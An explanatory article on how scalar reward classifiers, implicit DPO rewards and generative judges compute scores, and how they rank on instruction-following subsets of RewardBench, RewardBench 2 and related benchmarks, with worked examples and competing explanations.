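# Scalar classifiers, implicit DPO rewards and generative judges: how they rank at following criteria, and why

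## How the three families score an answer

A reward model scores a language model's answers to a prompt, so that software can rank them without asking a person each time. Its best-known use is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a training method that Lambert (2026) describes in three steps in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Developers train a language model to follow instructions, then collect human preferences between answers and fit a reward model to them, and finally use reinforcement learning to shift the language model towards answers with high scores. *REWARDBENCH 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) lists other uses. In best-of-N sampling, a language model writes N answers and the user receives the one with the highest score. In rejection sampling, the top-scoring answers become training data. An error in the scoring affects all of these uses. For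 example, if a reward model scores a fluent answer that ignores an instruction above a plainer one that follows it, training on those scores teaches the language model to ignore instructions.

Public benchmarks compare three families of reward model: scalar classifiers, implicit rewards and generative judges. Not all researchers group them this way. *LongRM* (2025), a paper on judging long texts, uses the same three families but calls the classifiers "discriminative". The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) counts implicit rewards as discriminative models because both output only a number. Another survey, *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), splits the generative family into models that output a probability and models that write a critique. The threefold division is the most useful for reading benchmark results because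 each family computes its score differently.

### The scalar classifier

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, split such a model into two parts. A large neural network turns the sequence into a vector h, the hidden representation, and a matrix then turns h into probabilities for the next token. To build a scalar classifier, developers drop the matrix and put a single vector u in its place:

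r(x, y) = ⟨u, h⟩

Here x is the prompt, y is the answer, and h is usually the hidden representation at the last token of the answer. The brackets stand for the dot product, which multiplies the matching entries of u and h and adds up the results to give one number per answer. Benchmarks list these models as "sequence classifiers" because they usually run on the same software as models that sort texts into categories.

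Nobody tells the classifier what number an answer deserves. The training data consist of preference pairs, each a prompt with a chosen and a rejected answer, and the Bradley-Terry model, a 1952 statistical model of paired comparisons, connects the scores to the choices:

P(y₁ beats y₂ | x) = exp(r₁) / (exp(r₁) + exp(r₂)) = σ(r₁ − r₂)

The logistic function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, a lead of 1 gives 0.73 and a lead of 3 gives 0.95. Training then minimises the Bradley-Terry loss, averaged over all the pairs:

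loss = −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected)

The loss is close to zero when the chosen answer scores far above the rejected one. When the chosen answer scores lower, the loss grows roughly in proportion to the gap, so the pairs that the model currently misorders influence its weights most.

The loss depends only on the difference between the two answers' scores, so adding the same constant to both doesn't change it, and that constant may vary from prompt to prompt. *RLBFF* (Wang, Zeng et al., 2025) points out that a score such as −14.5 is therefore meaningful only in comparison with the scores of other answers to the same prompt. A preference pair also records which answer won but not why. Annotators may have cared about accuracy, tone, length or obedience to an instruction, and the classifier learns whatever mixture of these predicts their choices.

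### The implicit reward

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced DPO, a method designed to avoid training a separate reward model. DPO still produces an implicit reward model as a by-product. It uses two language models. The policy π is the model being trained, and the reference model π_ref is normally a frozen copy of the policy from before preference training.

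The derivation starts from the goal of RLHF, which is to make the expected reward high while keeping the policy close to the reference. A constant β sets the price of moving away, with distance measured by the Kullback-Leibler divergence (the average log-ratio of the two models' probabilities, over answers drawn from the policy). For any reward r, the policy that strikes the best balance has a known form:

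π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

In words, take the probability that the reference gives each answer, scale it up or down according to the answer's reward, and divide by Z(x), the sum of these scaled values over all possible answers, so that the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x)

As it stands the formula is hard to use, because Z(x) is a sum over every text the model could write. But Z(x) depends on the prompt alone. Subtract the rewards of two answers to one prompt, and β log Z(x) appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign:

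r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) = β log(π(y₁|x)/π_ref(y₁|x)) − β log(π(y₂|x)/π_ref(y₂|x))

The Bradley-Terry model depends only on the difference between the rewards of two answers to the same prompt. DPO puts this difference into the same loss that trains a scalar classifier and adjusts the policy directly. After training, anyone who has the policy π and the reference model π_ref can score an answer by computing β log(π/π_ref). As with the classifier, scores for different prompts are not comparable.

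In principle, the implicit reward formula can express almost any preference that a purpose-built scoring layer can. Rafailov and colleagues prove, under mild assumptions, that for every reward function some policy yields an implicit reward that differs from it only by an amount depending on the prompt, which leaves all comparisons between answers to the same prompt unchanged. Razin and colleagues stress that developers can start both families from one language model and train them on the same data with the same loss, so that only the formula for r differs. If implicit rewards rank lower on some benchmark, the cause must therefore lie in the solution that training finds, the data or the starting models.

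The reference model is needed because raw probability is a poor measure of quality. An answer's log-probability is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, none of which is above zero, so longer answers and unusual words score lower regardless of quality. The reference model gives the answer's log-probability before preference training, and subtracting it leaves the change that training made.

*Evaluating Reward Models for Language Modeling* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024), the paper that introduced the first RewardBench, scored 14 DPO models with and without a reference model. Without the reference, every model's average score fell by between 4.5 and 18 points; Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct went from 82.2 to 64.2. On Chat Hard, the section with trick questions and subtly different instructions, all 14 lost roughly 10 to 31 points. On the easier Chat section, however, three Qwen1.5 chat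 models gained 25 points or more. The documentation for those models does not name the reference used in training, so one possible explanation is that the benchmark paired them with the wrong one. When the team deliberately used a similar but different base model as the reference, accuracy dropped to about the level of guessing. The reliability of published scores for an implicit reward therefore depends on the tester knowing which reference the developers used to train the policy.

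### The generative judge

A generative judge keeps the ordinary output of a language model and gives its verdict as text. It may be a general model with instructions in its prompt (a prompted judge) or a model trained further for the task (a dedicated judge). Lambert reprints an influential prompt from the chat evaluation MT-Bench. The prompt instructs the judge to compare two answers, explain the comparison briefly and then give a verdict of A, B or tie, disregarding the answers' order, their length and the names of the assistants. Those instructions address known weaknesses such as position bias, the tendency to prefer an answer because of where it appears.

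Judges report their verdicts in three formats:

- **Choosing.** The judge receives the prompt and all the candidate answers and names the best. It can compare them directly, but position bias can affect the result.
- **Rating.** The judge receives one answer at a time and gives it a number from 1 to 10, and the tester treats the numbers as rewards. The order of the answers no longer plays any part, but the scale is coarse.
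- **Yes or No.** The judge receives one answer and a question about it, such as whether it is accurate. The score comes from the probabilities that the model gives the two possible replies: r = log p("Yes") − log p("No").

Malik and colleagues ran judges in both of the first two formats, with four candidates per prompt, and reported the better result for each model. They found that judges that give ratings tend to give several candidates the same number. The Yes/No score, which Wang and colleagues use, largely avoids such ties because it varies continuously. It also has a natural zero, where Yes and No are equally likely, which a Bradley-Terry score lacks. Some Yes/No models write out their reasoning before the verdict, while others answer immediately with a single token and are hard to tell apart from scalar classifiers.

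Writing out its reasoning makes a judge much slower. In the comparison by Wang and colleagues, reasoning judges took more than ten seconds per task, while models that return a score directly took less than a tenth of a second.

### Criteria inside the prompt and outside it

"Following a criterion" covers two different tasks, and the scoring rules bear on them differently.

Sometimes the criterion is part of the prompt. Malik and colleagues give the example "Answer without the letter u" from Precise IF, the subset of their benchmark on precise instruction following, where small programs check whether an answer satisfies the constraint. All three families receive such a criterion, because the classifier's h depends on the whole prompt, the policy's probabilities are conditional on the prompt, and the judge's own prompt quotes it. Whether the constraint influences the score enough depends on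 the model's training and ability.

In the other setting, someone supplies a principle separately at the moment of scoring, such as clarity or absence of repetition. Wang and colleagues built PrincipleBench to test this, using 487 cases in which three annotators agreed that one answer fulfilled the principle and the other did not. A judge can take the principle as a third input, alongside the prompt and the answer. Ordinary classifiers and implicit rewards are criterion-blind because they compute r(x, y), which has no input for the principle.

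A short answer to a question should beat a thorough one under "be concise" and lose to it under "be comprehensive". A criterion-blind model ranks the pair the same way in both cases, so it gets exactly one right, unless it ties. This limit applies only when principles favor different answers. When one answer is clearer, more accurate and less repetitive than the other, a criterion-blind model can do well on a test of principles without receiving any of them. A tester could paste the principle into the prompt, but the model would then read it as a user's instruction. That is not quite the same task, because the answers were written for a prompt that did not contain the principle.

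### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. The prompt is "Name a sea animal. Answer without the letter u." The chosen answer is "Whale", the rejected answer is "Tuna", and β is 0.1.

| Quantity | "Whale" (chosen) | "Tuna" (rejected) | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier score r | 1.2 | 1.9 | Tuna (wrong) |
| Policy log-probability | −12 | −9 | Tuna (wrong, if used alone) |
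| Reference log-probability | −14 | −10 | not used alone |
| Implicit reward | 0.2 | 0.1 | Whale (right) |
| Judge's rating, 1 to 10 | 8 | 8 | tie |

The classifier gives the right answer a probability of σ(1.2 − 1.9) = σ(−0.7), or about 0.33. If this pair were in the training data, its loss would be −log 0.33, about 1.1, and the next update would push the two scores towards the correct order.

The implicit reward is 0.1 × (−12 + 14) = 0.2 for "Whale" and 0.1 × (−9 + 10) = 0.1 for "Tuna". The policy is still about 20 times as likely to write "Tuna" as "Whale", because the log-probabilities differ by 3. Under the reference model they differed by 4, which made "Tuna" about 55 times as likely. Preference training narrowed the gap, and the implicit reward measures that narrowing. A DPO model can therefore rank two answers correctly while remaining much more likely to produce the wrong one. A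 tester who left out the reference would mark the same model as wrong.

The judge may well have detected the banned letter but not lowered the score, or missed the letter. The two ratings of 8 don't show which happened. The same judge might have picked either answer if asked to choose between them.

### From scores to a benchmark result

Pairwise accuracy, the metric used in the first RewardBench, is the share of preference pairs in which the chosen answer gets the higher score. Random guessing gives 50%. Razin and colleagues count a tie as half a success. Under that rule, the classifier scores 0 on the example above, the implicit reward scores 1 and the judge scores 0.5.

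RewardBench 2 mostly uses best-of-four accuracy. Each prompt comes with one correct answer and three wrong ones, and the reward model succeeds if it scores the correct answer highest (a judge whose ratings tie for first place gets partial credit). This is stricter than pairwise accuracy because the correct answer has to beat three wrong answers instead of one. Guessing gives 25%, compared with 50% for pairwise accuracy, so a score of 45% is well above chance on this measure but below chance on the pairwise one.

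Where a test supplies a full order of several answers, from best to worst, Kendall's τ_b compares that order with the model's. Take every possible pair of answers. Let C be the number of pairs that both orders rank the same way and D the number that they rank in opposite ways. Then

τ_b = (C − D) / √((N − T₁)(N − T₂))

where N is the total number of pairs, T₁ is the number that the model ties and T₂ the number tied in the true order. The value runs from −1, a complete reversal, to 1, perfect agreement, and 0 means that the model's ranking is unrelated to the true one. With four answers there are six pairs. A model that swaps two neighbours and gets the rest right has C = 5 and D = 1, so τ_b = 4/6, or about 0.67. If it ties those two answers instead, τ_b is 5/√(5 × 6), or about 0.91. When there are no ties, pairwise accuracy over the same pairs equals (1 + τ_b)/2, so a τ_b of 0 corresponds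 to the familiar 50%. For a judge that rates every answer 8, the denominator is zero and τ_b has no value at all.

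## How each family ranked on instruction-following subsets

Much of the public evidence on whether reward models detect when a response violates an instruction comes from four test sets, two from 2024 and two from 2025. In all four, the instruction is part of the prompt, unlike in PrincipleBench, which a later section covers. The families' ranking changes from one test set to the next, and some of the changes make sense only if you know how the developers built the pairs.

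### Chat Hard, 2024

Lambert and colleagues scored more than 80 models when they released RewardBench. The part that tests instruction following is Chat Hard, a set of 456 preference pairs. All but 37 of them come from LLMBar, a collection that Zeng and colleagues assembled in 2023 to fool language models acting as judges. The LLMBar pairs fall into five groups:

- Natural (100 pairs): ordinary comparisons of chat answers.
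- Neighbor (134): the rejected answer responds to a similar prompt instead of the one the user gave.
- GPTInst (92): the same trick, except that GPT-4 wrote the similar prompt.
- GPTOut (47): GPT-4 wrote an unhelpful answer to serve as the rejected one.
- Manual (46): people wrote the trap by hand.

In an invented example of a Neighbor pair, a user asks for three rivers in France. The chosen answer just lists the Seine, Loire and Rhône, while the rejected answer is a well-organised description of three rivers in Germany. A model that rewards good writing will pick the German rivers. Rewarding length doesn't help either, because the benchmark's chosen answers are, by design, about as long as the rejected ones or shorter.

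The remaining 37 pairs come from MT-Bench. The chosen answers were rated 7 or 8 and the rejected ones 5 or 6, so these pairs test small differences in quality more than instruction following.

Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, a prompted judge, has the highest Chat Hard score, 80.6. That score may be unreliable, because one table in the paper lists the same version of Gemini twice, with scores of 80.6 and 63.5, and doesn't explain the difference. If 63.5 is right, the highest score is 76.8, from ArmoRM, a model with 8 billion parameters that is the best open model either way. Three versions of OpenAI's GPT-4, also prompted as judges, scored between 70.4 and 75.4.

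ArmoRM counts as a scalar classifier here because it returns one number per answer and *CAMEL* (2026), a paper on reward modeling, lists it among scalar reward models. Lambert and colleagues label it a "custom classifier" rather than a plain sequence classifier because it combines several objectives.

Two implicit rewards, Alibaba's Qwen1.5-14B-Chat (70.2) and Upstage's SOLAR-10.7B (68.6), scored just below GPT-4 and above every classifier except ArmoRM. Of the 25 models that scored above 60, 16 are implicit rewards, five are judges and only four are classifiers. On RewardBench as a whole, Qwen and SOLAR did much worse than ArmoRM, averaging 69.8 and 74.0 while ArmoRM averaged 89.0.

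Open judges did poorly. Llama-3-70B-Instruct, prompted to judge, scored 58.9. The Prometheus models were trained specifically to judge, but that didn't help with these traps. The 8x7B model scored 47.1 and the 7B model scored 49.1, both slightly worse than guessing.

The models at the top of the table score higher than is typical for their families. Across the full list, the median score is 55.5 for the 42 implicit rewards, 57.1 for the 14 judges and 49.8 for the 25 classifiers, so half the classifiers did no better than random guessing. Scores vary much more within families than between their medians, with classifiers ranging from 22.8 to 76.8 and implicit rewards from 33.6 to 70.2. The weakest implicit rewards mostly belong to a series built on the older Llama and Pythia models. Some models in that series were trained with KTO, another preference-training method, which the leaderboard's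 notes on Hugging Face classify as "DPO" because it also yields an implicit reward.

The classifiers were built as reward models, but most of the implicit rewards come from chat models trained with DPO, which nobody had tuned to score other models' answers. That makes the 70.2 more impressive, if it measures what it seems to.

### The Neighbor pairs

The implicit DPO rewards rank high because of the Neighbor group, where Qwen1.5-14B-Chat scored 83.6 and SOLAR 80.6. Among the classifiers, ArmoRM scored 67.9 and the much larger Starling-RM-34B only 31.3. Most generative judges also scored low, including GPT-4 Turbo at 53.0 and Llama-3-70B at 32.5, though Gemini 1.5 Pro reached 75.4.

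Neighbor pairs make up 29% of Chat Hard. The averages over the other 322 pairs are 84.8 for GPT-4 Turbo, 80.5 for ArmoRM, 69.9 for Llama-3-70B, 64.6 for Qwen1.5-14B-Chat and 63.7 for SOLAR. Five classifiers, including Starling at 68.0, beat every implicit reward on these pairs. The implicit rewards' weakness is clearest on the Natural pairs, which contain no deliberate trap. Qwen scored 71.0 on them and SOLAR 75.0, compared with 91.0 for Starling, 93.0 for ArmoRM and 97.0 for GPT-4 Turbo.

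Starling's score of 31.3 is too far below 50 to come from guessing. Starling distinguished the two answers fairly well but usually gave the wrong one the higher score. Reversing all its choices would give a score of about 68.7, slightly above ArmoRM's. A model can therefore do well on Neighbor pairs either by checking whether the answer fits the prompt or by being biased against attractive answers.

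Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat, the smallest Qwen model, seems to show the bias. It scored 75.4 on Neighbor, 22 points above GPT-4 Turbo, but picked the right answer in only 9 of 100 pairs in an easy part of RewardBench. The chosen answers in those pairs come from GPT-4 Turbo and the rejected ones from Alpaca 7B, a far weaker early chat model. The 4B Qwen model also scored 75.4 on Neighbor and got 8 of the 100 easy pairs right. A scorer that favours the less polished answer would produce both results regardless of the instruction. A mismatched reference model, already a suspected cause of the Qwen models' odd results on easy chat, could create that preference.

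But a mismatched reference model can't be the whole explanation. Tülu-2-DPO-70B is an implicit reward from the Allen Institute for AI, where most of the RewardBench team works, so it was unlikely to be tested with the wrong reference. It scored 97.5 on the easier Chat section, so it doesn't generally rank bad answers above good ones, but it still got 70.9 on Neighbor, a little above ArmoRM.

The GPTInst scores make it hard to attribute Tülu's result on Neighbor to a general skill at instruction following. As in Neighbor, the rejected answers in GPTInst respond to a similar prompt, but Tülu-2-DPO-70B scored only 34.8 there, compared with 77.2 for ArmoRM and 80.4 for GPT-4 Turbo. The 7B and 13B versions of Tülu 2 both scored 25.0. If implicit rewards were generally good at detecting answers to the wrong prompt, they should do well on both groups. Their advantage on Neighbor seems to depend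 on something about how its answers were written, but the scores alone don't identify what.

### The IFEval pairs, 2024

One way to remove the attractive wrong answer is to draw both answers from the same model and have a program check which one followed the instruction. Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) did this in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, as part of Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE), a benchmark from UC Berkeley. They objected to rejected answers produced by altering the prompt, as in LLMBar, because the mistakes may not resemble those a reward model encounters in real training.

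Their instruction-following pairs start from IFEval, an existing benchmark whose instructions a program can check. Four language models, among them GPT-4o-mini and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, each wrote 32 answers to every prompt in the sample, and the IFEval code marked each answer right or wrong. The researchers generally dropped prompts on which a model succeeded less than 10% or more than 90% of the time. They then drew five pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer from each remaining set of 32. The incorrect answers are therefore mistakes the model made while trying to follow the instruction.

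No model did well on these pairs. The nine classifiers scored between 54% and 64%, where guessing gives 50%. Three prompted judges, each tried with two judging prompts, scored between 56% and 58%. A baseline that uses only length scored 52%. InternLM2-7B-Reward, a classifier, scored highest, and six of the nine classifiers beat the best judge, Claude 3.5. ArmoRM, the best open model on Chat Hard, only tied with Claude 3.5.

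The judges' weakness was specific to this kind of task. On mathematics problems, which the team turned into pairs in the same way, Claude 3.5 scored 86% with the better of its two prompts, while the best classifier scored 79%. In 2024, a strong general model could detect a wrong solution much more reliably than a response that broke a formatting rule.

Frick and colleagues had another reason to distrust RewardBench. They trained language models with a selection of reward models and had people vote on the resulting answers. Among the top reward models, higher RewardBench scores correlated with worse trained language models. This finding applies to RewardBench as a whole rather than to Chat Hard specifically, but it weakens any argument that infers usefulness in training directly from a high rank.

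PPE's results contain no implicit rewards, so the test can't show whether their success on Neighbor carries over to answers from a single model.

### Precise IF, 2025

Malik and colleagues built Precise IF for RewardBench 2 by adding a constraint to each of a set of requests that people had typed to a chatbot. They checked by hand that each constraint suited its request, since a rule about variable names, for example, only makes sense for code. Five strong language models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, supplied the answers, and a small program tested each answer against its constraint. Each of the 160 items has one answer that meets the constraint and three that break it, and all four again come from the same model.

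The team took all four answers to each item from one model so that their general quality would be roughly equal and the constraint would be the main difference left. Otherwise, a poor answer that obeys the constraint could be compared with an excellent one that doesn't, and it isn't obvious which should win. The team also removed the harshest constraints, such as one requiring each word to start with the next letter of the alphabet, because obeying them ruined the answer. Since quality is roughly equal, a general preference for good writing earns few points, and so does a bias against it.

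Two prompted judges scored highest, Gemini 2.5 Flash with 55.3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with 54.4. Gemini 2.5 Pro followed with 46.9. The best classifier in the paper's table of top models, URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B, scored 45.0. Guessing would score 25.

The judges below those names have no advantage. GPT-4.1 scored 39.7, lower than seven of the ten 8B classifiers in the table, and GPT-4o scored 33.1, lower than all ten. The table's eight judges have a median of about 41.6, and its 17 classifiers (six of them trained by the benchmark's own team) have a median of 40.3. Scores vary more among the judges (33.1 to 55.3) than among the classifiers (35.0 to 45.0), and only the best judges lead on Precise IF. The models in the table were selected by their average over all six RewardBench 2 subsets, so neither median describes its family at large. Precise IF also has only 160 items, each worth 0.6 of a point,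 so differences of a few points may be luck.

Some smaller or older judges outscored larger or newer ones. Gemini 2.5 Flash beat the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro by more than eight points. Claude 3.7 Sonnet beat its successors, Claude Opus 4 (41.9) and Claude Sonnet 4 (35.9), and GPT-4.1 mini scored slightly higher than GPT-4.1. A later section discusses what makes a judge good at evaluating instruction following, using newer evidence such as *IF-RewardBench* (2026), which benchmarks judges on this task.

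The classifiers' best score fell from 64% on the IFEval pairs to 45.0% on Precise IF, the other same-model test, mostly because Precise IF requires picking the right answer out of four instead of two. If the scores of right and wrong answers follow two bell curves of equal width, a model that gets 64% of pairs right would pick the right answer out of four about 40% of the time, and one that gets 58% of pairs right would do so about 33% of the time. By this rough conversion, the classifiers of 2025 were about as good at checking constraints as those of 2024, and GPT-4o was about as good as Claude 3.5 had been. The real improvement came from Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

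### Focus, the successor to Chat Hard

RewardBench 2 also updates the LLMBar idea in a subset called Focus. For each of 495 prompts, Malik and colleagues had a language model rewrite the prompt slightly and then collected answers to the rewritten versions. Those answers are off-topic for the original prompt and serve as its three rejected candidates.

The order here is the reverse of the one on Precise IF. URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B scored 97.6, and four other classifiers beat the best judge, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, at 92.1. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 86.7 and GPT-4.1 scored 73.4. In 2024 most classifiers were near or below chance on the adversarial LLMBar pairs, but a year later the best of them almost never failed the same kind of test. Their developers evidently found a way to train for it, and the section on training data covers which data helped.

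Focus tests whether a model notices that an answer is about the wrong subject, an error that affects the meaning of the whole text. Precise IF often tests details that have little to do with meaning, such as whether a certain letter occurs anywhere. URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B was the best listed classifier on both subsets, but its two scores differ by more than 50 points, a gap that a single ranking for "instruction following" would hide.

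The table below sets the main results side by side. The number after each subset is the score from guessing.

| Subset | Family | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat Hard, 2024 (50) | Prompted judge | Gemini 1.5 Pro | 80.6 (second entry: 63.5) |
| | Scalar classifier | ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 76.8 |
| | Implicit reward | Qwen1.5-14B-Chat | 70.2 |
| | Implicit reward | SOLAR-10.7B | 68.6 |
| | Prompted judge | Llama-3-70B-Instruct | 58.9 |
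| | Scalar classifier | Starling-RM-34B | 57.2 |
| | Dedicated judge | Prometheus-8x7B | 47.1 |
| Neighbor pairs only, 2024 (50) | Implicit reward | Qwen1.5-14B-Chat | 83.6 |
| | Scalar classifier | ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 67.9 |
| | Prompted judge | Llama-3-70B-Instruct | 32.5 |
| | Scalar classifier | Starling-RM-34B | 31.3 |
| | Dedicated judge | Prometheus-8x7B | 29.1 |
| IFEval pairs, 2024 (50) | Scalar classifier | InternLM2-7B-Reward | 64 |
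| | Prompted judge | Claude 3.5 | 58 |
| Precise IF, 2025 (25) | Prompted judge | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 55.3 |
| | Prompted judge | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 54.4 |
| | Scalar classifier | URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B | 45.0 |
| | Scalar classifier | ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 41.9 |
| | Prompted judge | GPT-4.1 | 39.7 |
| | Prompted judge | GPT-4o | 33.1 |
| Focus, 2025 (25) | Scalar classifier | URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B | 97.6 |
| | Prompted judge | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 92.1 |
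| | Prompted judge | GPT-4.1 | 73.4 |

### Newer standings

Leaderboard rankings change quickly. ArmoRM had the highest overall score in the 2024 RewardBench paper, but by September 2025 it was 24th on the RewardBench leaderboard, according to *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026). The judges in the Precise IF table all date from 2024 or the first half of 2025, so the table describes the field as of mid-2025, even though Malik and colleagues published it at a conference in 2026.

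Figures from 2026 are patchy. Wizwand's *reward modeling*, a website that collects benchmark results, listed 57.5 as the best Precise IF score in mid-2026, without naming the model. If correct, that is only two points above Gemini 2.5 Flash. But the list is plainly incomplete, since its best Focus score is 90.3, well below the 97.6 in the original paper.

The true Precise IF record is probably higher than 57.5. The best overall RewardBench 2 score on the site is 92.1, by an unnamed model, compared with 77.2 in the 2025 paper. The overall score is the plain average of six subsets, so a model with 57.5 on Precise IF would need to average 99 on the other five to reach 92.1. A Stanford database with item-by-item results for 188 models on RewardBench 2 still classed the benchmark as unsaturated in August 2026, meaning that scores could still improve. Neither the site nor the database ranks models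 by family.

The largest gap in the newer results is the lack of implicit DPO rewards. None are among the 25 top models in the RewardBench 2 paper, though the team evaluated more than 100 models, so some may have scored too low to appear. *CAMEL* sorts its comparison models into only two groups, scalar and generative. *RewardBench* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) does list implicit rewards, but it is the conference version of the 2024 paper and its ranking of open models is the same.

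Researchers still study implicit rewards. In 2025, Razin and colleagues compared them with classifiers in a controlled study, rather than ranking the best models available. On the public benchmarks, the comparison of all three families relies on Chat Hard and on chat models from 2024 or earlier. Precise IF isolates constraint-following much better, but its published rankings cover only two of the three families.

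## Three explanations of the rankings

In the published results, classifiers lead on Focus, two prompted judges lead on Precise IF, and implicit rewards lead only on the Neighbor pairs. Some researchers explain such differences by architecture, meaning the way a model computes its score. Others point to the preference data and the base model. Benchmark builders add that scores depend on how the test was built. Most of them accept that there is more than one cause, but the explanations lead to different practical advice. If architecture is the main cause, a developer who needs a reward model for instruction following should choose the right type of model. If data is the main cause, the developer can keep the cheapest type and collect better preference pairs. If the rankings mainly reflect how the benchmarks were built, a high rank is a poor reason to choose any model.

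### Architecture

A classifier computes its score from h, the hidden representation of the whole answer. Language models tend to give texts with similar meanings similar representations, so training that raises the score of one answer tends to raise the scores of others that mean the same thing, even if they share few words. An implicit reward is a sum of contributions from individual tokens, so raising it for one answer may leave a paraphrase's score unchanged or even lower it. Razin and colleagues conclude that implicit rewards "rely more heavily on superficial token-level cues", and support this with a proof for a simplified case and controlled experiments.

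In the same experiments, implicit rewards did as well as classifiers or better when the subject changed, for instance from chat to mathematics. The theory also doesn't predict which should rank higher on a constraint like "answer without the letter u". A representation that mostly encodes meaning may carry little information about letters, which would fit the classifiers' high scores on Focus and low ones on Precise IF. Implicit rewards' sensitivity to individual tokens might even help on such constraints, but this is a guess, because the published Precise IF rankings include no implicit rewards.

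Developers of reasoning judges, which write out an analysis before the verdict, make another architectural argument, this one against classifiers. To check that an answer has exactly three paragraphs and never mentions price, a careful person would count the paragraphs, then reread the text for any mention of price. A classifier has to do all of this in one pass through the network, while a judge can write down each result and use it in the next step. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *RM-R1*, call scalar models "opaque, offering no intermediate reasoning steps". Their judge first labels the prompt as chat or reasoning. For chat, it writes a weighted list of criteria and compares the answers against it, and for mathematics or code, it first solves the problem itself. *Reward Reasoning Model* (2025) also reports that reasoning before assigning the reward improves judgments. The survey *Reward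 Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* makes the more general objection that classifiers "fail to exploit the model's next-token prediction capability".

On this view, a judge has to reason, not just write something down. Chen and colleagues describe the reasoning of earlier generative judges as "often superficial and unhelpful" and credit their own results partly to training the judge to reason. Two other papers tested models that can either reason or answer directly, which keeps the base model fixed. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) found that small Qwen 3 judges generally did worse without reasoning, even when helped by rubrics or several attempts. *Reasoning Is Not Free* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) concluded more narrowly that reasoning helps "when evaluation requires explicit verification", which in its tests mostly meant mathematics and code.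 Where the better answer is obvious, reasoning mainly adds computation, and sometimes it introduces irrelevant considerations that make the verdict worse.

That makes the argument strong for Precise IF and weak for Focus. The best judges' scores from 2025 fit this pattern.

The single-token Yes/No judge is generative, but it writes no steps, and Razin and colleagues found that their main conclusions about classifiers also hold for it. Under both architectural arguments, it therefore belongs with the classifiers. Both arguments depend on how a model computes its score, which its family name indicates only roughly.

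### Data and base model

Malik and colleagues trained classifiers in a controlled setup, varying the base model and the preference data. They report that abilities from post-training, the stage that turns a raw language model into an assistant, "appear to carry over" to the classifier. One collection of preference data was better for Focus and safety, and another was better for factuality. A classifier needs a base model that represents whether an answer obeys the instruction, and it needs preference pairs that teach it to use that information. If either is missing, the score will be low, but a low score is little evidence of what classifiers could learn from a better base model or better data.

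Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) hypothesise in *Skywork-Reward-V2* that the brittleness of open reward models "stems primarily from limitations in preference datasets". To test this, they kept the ordinary classifier design and the plain Bradley-Terry loss, and focused on curating 26 million preference pairs. Their classifier based on Llama 3.1 8B scored 66.2 on Precise IF, compared with 42.5 for Skywork's earlier classifier on the same base model. An experimental version with more data scored 67.8.

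These results overturn the order in the RewardBench 2 paper, where Gemini 2.5 Flash led on Precise IF with 55.3. The judges' lead lasted about a month. Both scores are well above the record that Wizwand still listed in mid-2026. These scores are hard to reconcile with any claim that a classifier can't learn to check constraints because it doesn't write out intermediate steps.

Data can't be the whole explanation. When Liu and colleagues trained a classifier on the same 26 million pairs but started from Qwen3-8B, it scored 49.1 on Precise IF, 17 points lower than with Llama. They also found that, among existing classifiers built on Gemma-2-27B, the variants with altered loss functions did worse on average than the original. They caution that this may not hold for other models.

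The base model matters even more for a prompted judge, because the tester adds only a prompt. *IF-RewardBench* found that larger judges did better within several model families, and calls model scale "a key performance driver". The leading judges are also among the strongest language models of their time, whereas most of the classifiers they are compared with start from open models with 8 to 70 billion parameters. A judge may therefore outrank a classifier simply because its base model is stronger.

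### Benchmark fit

Most of those who argue that scores depend on the benchmark build benchmarks themselves, and they usually make the argument about earlier ones. Frick and colleagues object to LLMBar, for example, and *IF-RewardBench* describes many existing tests as "susceptible to evaluation bias" because no human checked their preference pairs.

How wrong answers are produced affects how hard they are to detect. While building their factuality subset, Malik and colleagues compared errors that models made naturally with errors that they told models to make. The natural errors were harder to detect, and reward models seemed "adept at picking up on induced errors". But a harder test doesn't necessarily change the ranking. Scores on the different versions of the subset correlated above 0.85, so the models stayed in roughly the same order. LLMBar is a better example of a changing ranking,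 since Tülu-2-DPO-70B scored slightly higher than ArmoRM on Neighbor but far lower on GPTInst.

Judges' scores also depend on the protocol. *IF-RewardBench* tests judges with a checklist, where they decide whether an answer meets each constraint, and without one, where they compare whole answers. DeepSeek-V3.2 reached a τ_b of 0.395 with the checklist and 0.288 without it. The paper's most striking contrast is between Gemini 3 Pro, at 0.609, and the dedicated reward models, all below 0.2. But Gemini 3 Pro's score comes from the test with the checklist, and the dedicated reward models took only the test without it.

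The classifiers also did worse than Gemini 3 Flash in a like-for-like comparison without the checklist. Gemini scored 0.513, while the best dedicated model scored 0.133, which means it put roughly 57% of pairs in the right order. That model was the same Skywork classifier that scored 66.2 on Precise IF. Not all judges did well, however, as the prompted Qwen-2.5-72B scored only 0.048.

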